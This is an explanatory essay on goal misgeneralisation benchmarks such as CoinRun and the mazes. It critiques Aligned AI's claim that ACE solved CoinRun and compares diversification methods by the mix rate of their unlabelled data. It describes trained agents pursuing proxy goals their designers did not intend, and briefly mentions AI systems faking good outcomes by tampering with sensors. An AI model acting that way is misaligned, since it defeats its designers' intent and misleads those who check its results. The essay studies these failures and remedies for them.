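# What it should take to count a goal misgeneralisation benchmark as solved

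## What does a goal misgeneralisation benchmark test, and what does it hide?

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant it to learn (the intended goal). A proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it later. In a goal misgeneralisation benchmark, researchers train a system on data that fit both goals equally well, put it into situations where the two goals call for different behaviour, and record which goal it follows. The best-known benchmarks are simple video games and mazes.

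*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with specification gaming, in which a system exploits a poorly chosen reward. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct in every training situation, because the reward is also correct for a different goal in those situations.

Researchers use these benchmarks to test remedies for goal misgeneralisation. A remedy can score well because it is good at finding intended goals, or because its designers knew which goals were competing and built it around them.

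### CoinRun and the definition

CoinRun is a small platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a coin is at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

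Agents learn the game by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward. In CoinRun the only reward comes from the coin. The agent's policy is the rule it ends up with for choosing actions based on what it observes. The training distribution is the range of levels the agent learns on, and the test distribution is the range researchers measure it on afterwards.

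Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the test levels but not the training levels. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right end, and then tested it with the coin placed at random. The agent ran and jumped competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin, picking it up only when it happened to bump into it.

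Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper that also claims to solve the game, put the definition compactly. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the test environments, and let $\pi^R$ be a policy that maximises the expected value of $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralises if there is another reward $R'$ such that

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

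In other words, the agent behaves like a maximiser of $R'$ in both sets of environments, but a maximiser of $R$ would behave that way only in training. In CoinRun, $R$ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and $R'$ gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right end. On the training levels, these are the same event.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

An agent can also score badly because it has lost its skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both this failure and goal misgeneralisation in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and did far worse than a random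 policy would have. Only the second case is goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate lost skill in CoinRun by corrupting the contrast of the agent's picture in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 version of their 2021 work.

The definition needs a restriction on $R'$, because an $R'$ can be found to fit any behaviour. Even a random agent perfectly maximises a reward that pays for exactly what it did. Koch and colleagues therefore ascribe a goal to an agent only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their 2022 calculation compares how probable a path is if a goal-seeking agent produced it with how probable it is if a "device", a fixed table of responses, produced it. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, the same as for a policy that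 found the real goal. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered everywhere else.

They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A more practical check is to score the agent on the proxy goal as well, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does. If an agent earns little true reward but a high proxy reward on the same levels, incompetence is a poor explanation for its failure.

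The definitions still differ in some details. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting; otherwise they count the case as a failure of capability. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the 2022 account formally defines goal-directedness but never defines how low a "low reward" has to be. That gap matters when deciding whether a benchmark is solved, because the thresholds for failure and success are closely related.

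### The first experiments, and what became of them

CoinRun was one of four set-ups in the original work. The others were these.

- **First maze.** In training, a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner. With the cheese placed at random, the agent went to the corner anyway.
- **Second maze.** The agent learned to reach a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It went by colour almost every time; the 2022 version puts the share at 89% of 102 runs.
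- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, test levels twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory display.

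In the last design, "collect keys" is an imperfect proxy because only chests give reward, whereas in CoinRun and the mazes the proxy fits the training reward exactly.

In a follow-up CoinRun experiment, reported in the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So there were at least three candidate goals: get the coin, get to the wall, or move right. Moving the coin separates the first from the other two, but separating the wall from the direction took a second test, with the permeable wall.

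These experiments are old and their agents are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the environments in two ways. The first is as the standard illustration of the problem. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) calls the two versions of CoinRun the flagship pair for demonstrating it, and *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, retells the "classic" experiment as evidence about AI systems in general. The second is for controlled experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt three environments as grid worlds (a maze with cheese in the corner, a maze with cheese and a dish, and keys and chests) so that they could control how many training levels distinguish between the goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of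 maze tasks, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They chose a toy setting so that they could vary the training history systematically.

### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Suppose one laboratory wants an agent that collects coins, and another wants an agent that reaches the end of the level. The second laboratory has put a coin at the end as a marker. Both supply the same levels and rewards, so a training method started from the same random seed gives them the same agent. Once the coin moves, that agent will do the wrong thing for one of them. Analysing the training data more cleverly would not help, because the data are identical. The first laboratory will get the agent it wants only if the learner's built-in preference (its inductive bias) happens to favour coins, or if the learner receives more information about what the laboratory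 wants.

In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from her past choices. She chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her true weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night, which give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 give them 9, 1 and 3. Both sets rank her choice first, and both also fit the other choice in the training data. But the second set describes somebody who likes expensive night flights, and an assistant that learns these weights will book them.

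*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the point as a theorem. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. If a training strategy may return any agent that is fully capable in such an environment, and the two objectives diverge substantially elsewhere, then the strategy may return an agent that pursues the wrong one. The theorem does not give a rate at which this will happen, only that it is possible.

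Abdel Sadek and colleagues work with a one-sided condition. A level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. One direction is enough, because pursuing the proxy perfectly then never costs any reward, and so training never pushes against it. (A few training levels that do separate the goals change the situation, though how many it takes varies with the environment.)

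When the data leave the choice open, small and irrelevant factors can decide it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified form of the second maze and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes. The agents appeared to prefer colour because they had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed and retraining could change the preference. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to influence the agents more than colour did, the reverse of the original finding.

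When training leaves a choice open, an agent can still have a stable, coherent preference that its designers never chose. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent. These scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, although nothing in training had rewarded such a ranking.

One might object that the test is unfair because the training levels don't show whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level. Koch and colleagues anticipate this and reply that the impossibility of identifying the true reward is precisely what makes the problem hard. The danger is real, since a designer who wanted coins still gets an agent that runs past them. But the objection does apply to the score, which depends on what the designer wanted. In the second maze, going for the yellow star is a mistake only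 if the designer wanted an agent that collects gems. If the aim was to collect yellow things, the same runs count as successes.

### The parts of a benchmark, and who knows what

A goal misgeneralisation benchmark has four parts. The table shows them for CoinRun, assuming the system is trained in the ordinary way and has no access to the test levels until researchers score it.

| Part | In CoinRun | What the system receives | What the researcher also knows |
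|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Levels with the coin at the right end; reward for getting it | All of it | The coin's position never varies |
| Competing goals | "Get the coin"; "get to the right end" | No statement of either | Both goals, and which one is intended |
| Separating test | Levels with the coin at random positions | Nothing before the test | Which feature of the level will change |
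| Score | Share of levels in which the agent gets the coin | Nothing | What counts as success |

The right-hand column gives the benchmark's hidden ambiguity, meaning the set of goals that the training data does not distinguish and the way the test separates them. This is hidden from the system but seldom from the people who build remedies, since the original papers describe it in full, usually with a picture.

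The score also includes accidental successes, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins on the way. Armstrong and colleagues measured this with a script that picked at random among three rightward moves. It got the coin in 55.50% of test levels, against 59.13% for a normally trained agent. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's reward barely changed. Almost all of a score near 60% is therefore accidental, though it looks like partial success. A perfect score can also be impossible, as in the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where some test levels are unsolvable. They therefore use the performance of agents trained entirely on levels that separate the goals as the attainable maximum.

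Researchers also choose the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice. This selection also affects remedies, because a benchmark is published when an ordinary agent is known to pursue a particular proxy in it, and anyone who then designs a method for that benchmark can start out knowing the proxy. CoinRun has two candidate goals, so knowing which one is intended is one bit of information, and the designer has it before writing any code.

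## What happened when CoinRun was declared solved?

In September 2023 Aligned AI, a small company in Oxford, announced that it had beaten the version of CoinRun in which the coin moves. In the paper behind the announcement, Armstrong and colleagues write that their agent ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) "can solve" the CoinRun challenge without any new reward information from the test levels. They describe most of the procedure, so readers can look for places where knowing about the moving coin might have helped.

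### The procedure

ACE is a diversification method, which means it learns several hypotheses that agree on the training data and disagree on new, unlabelled data. Earlier diversification methods were for classifiers, and Armstrong and colleagues knew of no previous attempt to use one in reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, the hypotheses are about what earns the reward. The procedure has five steps.

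1. The agent plays levels with the coin at the right end and gathers examples of situations that did and did not bring a reward. Each example consists of the last two screen images, because the character has momentum, and a bar whose shade of grey encodes the action.
2. The agent explores 50 test levels, moving mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward.
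3. The ACE algorithm compares these images with the examples from training and produces two candidate reward functions, $R_0$ and $R_1$. $R_0$ corresponds to reaching the right end, $R_1$ to getting the coin.
4. A human overseer looks at two images, one that scores highly under each candidate, and picks the one with the right goal. This is one bit of information.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on test levels. Its own estimate of $R_1$ takes the place of the reward.

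Armstrong and colleagues then tested the agent on 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins. They also tested a "prudent" agent, which maximises the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$ instead of relying on the human choice.

### What the scores mean

| Agent | Human choice | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | None | 55.50% | 0 |
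| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | None | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent | One bit | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper describes ACE's result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That figure is ACE's margin over the script divided by the standard agent's margin over the script (16.20 / 3.63 ≈ 4.5). But ACE got the coin in only 21% more levels than the standard agent, and it still missed the coin in more than 14,000 of the 50,000 levels.

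A ratio with such a small denominator depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With the same two agents, the ratio would have been 2.4 if the script had scored 50% and 12 if it had scored 58%. The script was also not the only reasonable baseline. Langosco and colleagues had used the rate at which an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their score for the standard agent is quite different from the original one. They add that one of the original authors confirmed the difference in baselines and considered the new scoring reasonable.

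The 12.57-point difference between ACE and the standard agent doesn't depend on the baseline. It is also far too large to be explained by which test levels were sampled, because with 50,000 levels the sampling error of each score is only about 0.2 points. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, because the paper gives one score per agent and no spread over repeated training runs. In the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a new random seed was sometimes enough to change an agent's preference.

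The prudent agent is 6.29 points above the standard one, so half of the 12.57 points came without the human's help. This is arguably the more interesting result, because it shows what ACE could do before anyone told it which goal was intended. It may understate how well ACE had separated the two goals. In the original environment, touching the coin ends the level, so an agent with a reward for both goals must reach the right end first and then come back to collect both. The paper doesn't say whether the same rule applied here, or how long the prudent agent trained on test levels.

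Armstrong and colleagues also show what the agents did in individual levels. In one, the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stays on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to a coin near them. The ACE agent behaves as a coin-seeking agent should in both levels, which is better evidence about its goal than the scores are. But these are selected levels, and a count of how often each agent turned back for a coin it had passed would have been more convincing.

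### Would a designer who didn't know have done the same?

Suppose a designer has the training levels and knows that something will change in the test, but not what. It could be the coin, the monsters or the colours. How much of the ACE procedure would this designer have chosen anyway?

The format of the examples is not suspicious, because the character has momentum wherever the coin is. Access to the test levels matters more. Langosco and colleagues used a zero-shot protocol in their main experiments, so the agent never saw the test environment in training. ACE used test levels to form its hypotheses and then trained on them, so its 71.70% is a score on an easier task than the original. Armstrong and colleagues are open about this, and a designer who knew nothing about the coin might have made the same choice, because designers can often collect unlabelled data from the place where a system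 will work. But that designer could not have been sure that the data would distinguish the goals. Here all 50 levels came from the set with randomly placed coins, so the coin was not at the right end in nearly all of them.

Moving mainly right is the obvious choice in a game that starts at the far left. It also carries the agent past coins in the middle of the level, and images of those coins distinguish the two goals. The choice of 50 levels and 50 time steps is less obvious, and the paper doesn't explain it. In a *Fortune* article about the company, Kahn (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many examples. So the team had seen results from at least two sample sizes, and the published run was not its only run on the benchmark. This is ordinary development work and doesn't show that anyone picked 50 for its score.

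A designer without inside knowledge might well have started with two hypotheses, because the benchmark has two named goals and two is the smallest number that allows any disagreement. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), who published a loss function for ACE, use two in all their experiments in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It is less clear that the designer would have succeeded with two. CoinRun has at least three candidate goals, as the experiment with the permeable wall showed, and the second hypothesis may not be one that anybody cares about. Daniels and colleagues warn that hypotheses may come to disagree about unrelated features while still doing well on the labelled data. In CoinRun such a feature might be the background or a nearby monster. In the published run the second hypothesis was the coin, but the paper doesn't say how often other runs produced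 something else.

Letting a human choose the goal is easier to defend than it may look, since nobody can tell from the training data which of the two laboratories the agent is meant for. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that the agent will eventually be able to choose for itself, and they leave this to later papers. But an agent that always chose the coin would be wrong for the laboratory that wants its agent to reach the end of the level.

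One bit of human input is enough because the choice has already been narrowed to two candidates, one of which is right, and a person can recognise the right one from a picture. If neither candidate had been the coin, the bit would have been useless. The paper describes the choice in the conditional (the human "would select" the second image) and doesn't identify who made it. A member of the team would have known the answer in advance, though anyone told that the aim was to collect coins would presumably have picked the same image.

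The team also gives no reason for the last step, 100,000 time steps of further training. They may have fixed that number beforehand, or they may have stopped there because the agent was by then getting many coins on test levels. The second would be oracle selection, which means using labelled test data to choose a setting.

The largest gap is the algorithm itself, which Armstrong and colleagues call "proprietary". They give neither its loss function nor its settings, and Kahn reported that a patent was pending. Readers therefore can't check whether the team set anything inside ACE to suit CoinRun, such as the expected rate of disagreement between the two hypotheses. The team may have adjusted the algorithm until one of the hypotheses was the coin. Nothing in the paper shows that they did, and a record of the runs they abandoned would show whether it happened.

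### Comparisons the paper lacks

A ceiling agent, trained with the true reward on levels with randomly placed coins, would show what percentage of coins is attainable. The ceiling is probably below 100%, since even a skilful agent will sometimes run into a monster. If it were 75%, ACE would have covered 83% of the gap between the script's score and the ceiling, and "solve" would be a fair description. If it were 95%, ACE would have covered only 41% of the gap, and "solve" would be generous.

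It would also help to know how well an agent does when trained on the true reward for the same 100,000 steps, which is only 0.05% of the 200 million steps that the standard agent had. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* found signs that a standard CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If ACE's agent started from a similar state, it had to learn to recognise coins in those 100,000 steps, so some of its misses may come from too little training rather than a faulty reward function. If an agent trained on the true reward for as long did no better, that would be strong evidence for $R_1$.

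The standard agent had no training on test levels, so part of ACE's lead could come from familiarity with them. Familiarity is unlikely to explain most of the lead, because practice at running right would not teach an agent to turn back for a coin, but the paper doesn't measure how much it explains. One could check this by training the standard agent on test levels for 100,000 steps with a reward for reaching the right end. A second control could replace $R_1$ with a single reward function learned from the same examples without diversification. This would show whether ACE needed two hypotheses to find the coin.

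Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE in one environment, although Langosco and colleagues had published the code for the other environments. Each would have tested a different part of the procedure.

- In the first maze, an agent that moves mainly right would soon be stuck against a wall. The team would have needed another way to explore, and the choice would have shown how much that step depends on the game.
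- In the second maze, the choice is between a colour and a shape, so both candidate goals are visible objects. A method that is merely good at preferring objects to places would have no advantage there.
- In keys and chests, the examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations already show that picking up a key earns nothing. There is much less for a second hypothesis to resolve. If ACE improved the agent there as well, the likely cause would be the extra training on test levels.

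In the original work, Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This result isn't directly comparable to ACE's, because those agents received a reward for the misplaced coins. But it shows that a little information about the moving coin can change the outcome, which is a reason to ask how much of it a designer may have passed on unintentionally.

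### Claims and reception

The paper's conclusion calls generalisation in one test environment "a good start", and the experiment supports that. The authors also write that ACE should be able to solve many of the test problems in goal misgeneralisation, and could scale to a full solution, because it does not depend on a particular model. Elsewhere they say the result shows that the problem is solvable, and they call ACE a strong candidate to beat benchmarks for generalisation to new kinds of data. But the experiment offers no evidence about other environments, and an algorithm that can run on many kinds of model won't necessarily find the intended goal in them.

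Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, was less modest and presented the company as the first to "surpass" CoinRun. According to the release, ACE notices the change in the test levels and works out that it should go for the coin, "just as a human would". The release does not mention that a human picked the goal. Its description fits the score without that human choice, which is 65.42%. In the release, chief executive Rebecca Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" and the benchmark the linchpin for vehicles that can drive through unfamiliar cities.

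Kahn was more careful in one respect, calling the result important if it held up in real-world testing, but he left out the human choice too. In his account, ACE forms two hypotheses, tests which of them better explains the new data, and repeats this until one fits. The paper's procedure includes no such test, and it is hard to see what one could consist of, since the new levels contain no reward and both hypotheses fit the old ones. Kahn also described the baseline as an agent that acts at random, but it was a script that moved right at every step. A random agent would probably get far fewer coins. Readers told that the standard agent was only about 4% better than random play would have thought it had learned almost nothing, although it had learned to get through the levels competently.

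Kahn also reported that the company next aimed to reduce the number of examples from 50 until the system could find the right objective the first time it was given unfamiliar data. That would bring ACE close to the original benchmark's zero-shot rules, which were relaxed for the 2023 result.

Commenters on the online announcement raised some of the same doubts. One asked what ACE was. Another wondered how it could overcome a strong pull towards simple features without much pre-training or domain knowledge. In a longer reply, a commenter questioned whether the problem matters for advanced systems, arguing that an AI capable of doing science would notice that two goals fit its experience, consider both, and find out which was right by experiment or by asking. That is a reasonable account of what such a system should do, but in CoinRun only asking would work. In the test levels, an agent gets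 no reward for reaching either the coin or the wall, so it can't learn by experiment which goal is right. The commenter also assumes that an agent able to find out what its designers meant would act on the answer.

### Later work

Daniels and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, disclosed much of what had been secret about the method. They tested ACE on images, text and measurement tampering, where a classifier has to distinguish real good outcomes from ones an AI system has faked by interfering with the sensors. In the tampering tests, ACE did well but did not beat the best existing method. None of these tasks has an agent that acts for a reward, so the results extend ACE to new kinds of data but do not confirm the CoinRun scores.

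Other researchers tried different methods on these games. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* let the CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues favoured training levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the attainable reward, and they varied how much those levels revealed about the hidden ambiguity in the goal. In one experiment they trained agents with the cheese only within a small square around its usual corner, varied the size of the square, and then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Their method helped in some cases even with this limited training, while agents trained on randomly drawn levels did badly at every size. These agents received a reward on levels where the intended goal and the unintended one required different behaviour, and ACE did not, so the scores are not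 comparable. The design is still a good model for what the ACE experiment lacked, because it shows how well a remedy works as the training levels reveal less about the ambiguity.

Brown and Young used many pairs of objects and so covered more than the single kind of change in the ACE experiment, but they wanted to predict which goals agents would pursue and did not test remedies. No outside group appears to have repeated the ACE experiment on CoinRun, and repeating it exactly would be difficult without the settings used in 2023.

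## How does knowledge of the ambiguity get into a method?

Nobody outside Aligned AI can check what the 2023 version of ACE assumed about CoinRun. The version that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025 is easier to inspect, and so are two rival diversification methods. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT. All three methods train classifiers using a formula that suits a particular kind of unlabelled data, so a designer who knows what a benchmark's unlabelled data look like can choose a formula to match.

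### One objective, three penalties

Lee and colleagues use the example of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. All the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so it could classify them by the animal or by the background. A diversification method also uses unlabelled photographs, some showing cows on sand, and penalises its hypotheses for agreeing on the unlabelled photographs. Ideally, one hypothesis learns to recognise animals and another learns to recognise backgrounds.

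Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write the objective for $K$ hypotheses as

$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}(h_i)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}A(h_i,h_j).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ is the error of hypothesis $h_i$ on the labelled data, $A(h_i,h_j)$ measures how much two hypotheses agree on the unlabelled data, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly agreement is penalised. DivDis and D-BAT differ mainly in how they define $A$.

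DivDis penalises mutual information, which measures how much one hypothesis's prediction reveals about the other's:

$$A_{\text{DivDis}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,P(\hat y_1)\,P(\hat y_2)\big).$$

The first term is zero when the two hypotheses' predictions are statistically independent. If each hypothesis predicts both labels equally often, independent predictions disagree on half of the examples. The second term keeps each label's share of the predictions close to a value the designer sets, usually its share in the training data.

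D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the hypotheses disagree on everything. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to label 1 for an unlabelled example. The penalty is the average over all such examples of

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

D-BAT trains the first hypothesis in the ordinary way, then trains a second to disagree with it. The penalty depends on the probability that the two predictions differ, and it reaches zero only if they are certain to differ every time.

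The 2025 version of ACE trains its hypotheses to disagree on only some of the unlabelled examples. With two hypotheses, it repeats this for each batch of data.

1. For each unlabelled example, it calculates how likely the hypotheses are to predict 0 and 1 respectively, and how likely they are to predict 1 and 0.
2. For each of these two patterns, it selects the $k$ examples that fit the pattern best.
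3. It trains the hypotheses to follow the pattern more confidently on the selected examples and ignores the rest.

The designer determines $k$ by setting a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled examples on which the competing concepts disagree. In a batch of 64 images, with the bound split equally between the patterns, a bound of 0.5 selects 16 images for each pattern and a bound of 0.1 selects three. If the concepts conflict in only six of the 64 images, a bound of 0.5 forces the hypotheses to disagree on at least 26 images where they should agree.

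Daniels and colleagues worked out when the correct pair of concepts gets the lowest possible penalty. This matters because a method whose penalty is lower for some other pair will tend to move away from the right answer during training. For DivDis with two concepts, the correct pair gets the lowest penalty only if the mix rate is exactly

$$r^{*}=q_1(1-q_2)+(1-q_1)\,q_2,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of unlabelled examples that the two concepts label 1. If both shares are one half, $r^{*}$ is 0.5. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.26.

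| Method | Hypotheses with the lowest penalty | Mix rates at which the correct pair has the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Statistically independent | 0.5 if both concepts give balanced labels, otherwise $r^{*}$ |
| D-BAT | Disagree on every example | 1 |
| ACE | Disagree confidently on a set share of examples | Any rate, provided the assumed bound for each pattern is not too high |

Choosing a penalty thus amounts to choosing a mix rate, even if the designer never thinks about mix rates. Lee and colleagues preferred independence for a different reason. A hypothesis and its exact opposite disagree on everything, yet both rely on the same feature. Their argument is sensible, and nothing suggests that they fitted the formula to a benchmark. But independence happens to suit the usual benchmarks, whose default mix rates are typically close to 0.5, according to Daniels and colleagues.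 In the test data for Waterbirds, a set of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water, the makers put half of each kind of bird on each background. Outside benchmarks, the rate depends on how often the misleading cue fails, and there is no reason for that to be half the time.

### The same square, two methods, two answers

A two-dimensional example from Benoit and colleagues shows how much depends on the unlabelled data. The points lie in a square centred on the origin, and the labelled points fill only the upper left quarter (label 0) and the lower right quarter (label 1). The true rule gives label 1 to every point to the right of the vertical axis, while a spurious rule gives it to every point below the horizontal axis. Both rules fit all the labels, but they conflict in the other two quarters.

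Benoit and colleagues assume that the first hypothesis is the spurious rule and every hypothesis is a straight line through the centre. They then ask which second hypothesis each method finds. For a fair comparison with D-BAT, they use a version of DivDis that also trains its hypotheses one after the other.

Suppose first that the mix rate is 1, so all the unlabelled points are in the two conflicting quarters. D-BAT searches for a rule that disagrees with the first hypothesis on all of these points, and the only such rule that also fits the labels is the true one. DivDis searches for a rule that disagrees with the first hypothesis on half of them. It finds a diagonal line that cuts both conflicting quarters in two, fits every label, and is wrong on half of the unlabelled points.

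When the mix rate is 0.5, the unlabelled points are spread evenly over the whole square. The true rule disagrees with the first hypothesis at exactly half of the points, so DivDis finds it. D-BAT now also penalises agreement in the two quarters where the labels already determine the answer. In the proof, its second hypothesis becomes the exact opposite of the first and gets every training label wrong. The proof assumes fully confident hypotheses, for which the penalty for agreeing is infinite, but Benoit and colleagues saw the same result with ordinary linear classifiers.

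For mix rates in between, the error of DivDis follows from simple counting. Let $m$ be the mix rate, from 0.5 to 1. The second hypothesis has to agree with the first on half of the unlabelled points. It already agrees on all points in the quarters without conflict, which make up a share $1-m$, so it must agree on a further $m-\tfrac12$ in the conflicting quarters. Agreeing with the spurious rule there means being wrong, so the share of conflicting points that it gets wrong is

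$$w=\frac{m-\tfrac12}{m}.$$

This is zero at a mix rate of 0.5, a third at 0.75 and a half at 1. The labelled data, the hypotheses and the penalty are the same throughout.

The designers of the two methods had each used a square like this, but with different unlabelled points. Lee and colleagues spread theirs over all four quarters, where independence gives the true rule. Pagliardini and colleagues compared the two penalties using unlabelled points from only the conflicting quarters. On those points, minimising mutual information gave the diagonal line and maximising disagreement gave the true rule. They concluded that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use", but Benoit and colleagues prove that this holds only for unlabelled data like Pagliardini's. Each team had tested its penalty on a toy problem with a mix rate that suited that penalty, probably without intending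 to.

### Unlabelled data for real images

Benoit and colleagues repeated the comparison with images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks. The researchers varied how often this pairing held in the unlabelled images, which they report as the "spurious ratio" (one minus the mix rate). D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from a method's best value. Adjusting $\alpha$ or the number of hypotheses did not make up the loss.

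Daniels and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged over six image and text datasets at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. The two papers agree about which rate suits which method. This is some reason to trust Daniels and colleagues' finding that rival methods are fragile, even though they were promoting a competing method, because Benoit and colleagues were not.

The source of the unlabelled images matters too. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on digits joined to cars and trucks, it reached 73.3% accuracy with unlabelled images from the test distribution. With unlabelled images that showed frogs, cats and other subjects instead of vehicles, it reached 58.0%, against 50.0% for ordinary training. The difference was smaller when clothes replaced the vehicles (94.8% and 89.0%), and there was none for coloured digits. So D-BAT doesn't always need data from the test distribution,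 but it may do much better with them.

The theorem that supports D-BAT requires unlabelled data that contain the competing features in new combinations. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails if unlabelled examples are too easy to distinguish from labelled ones. The second hypothesis can then fit the labels with the same feature as the first, detect which examples are unlabelled, and reverse its predictions for those. A designer therefore needs unlabelled data that look like the training data but combine the competing features differently. It is hard to be sure that the data do this without knowing what the features are.

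In an experiment with chest X-rays, this knowledge was used explicitly to choose the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis to detect a collapsed lung. Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss the patients who still need treatment. For the unlabelled data, the researchers sampled equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain. To do this, somebody had to know that drains were the problem and which X-rays showed one. On patients without a drain, the area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. This modest gain is little evidence of how DivDis would do with a misleading cue that nobody had noticed.

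### Architecture and the number of hypotheses

A diversification method also depends on which rules its network learns easily. Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis and D-BAT with several architectures and kinds of pretraining on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match in training, and on Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The second-best choice scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no model was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was a poor predictor of these results. ViT-Dino ranked third on ImageNet but failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

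A designer who searches through architectures with labelled test data can therefore gain as much as many new methods do. The best architecture would be hard to find any other way, because it also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues demonstrated this with D-BAT and two networks, a plain multilayer network and ResNet18, which is designed for images. For each network, they chose a misleading rule that it readily learns, and they kept only training images on which both rules gave the correct label. They made two sets of unlabelled images. In the first, the plain network's rule was always wrong and ResNet18's was wrong half the time. In the second, these error rates were swapped.

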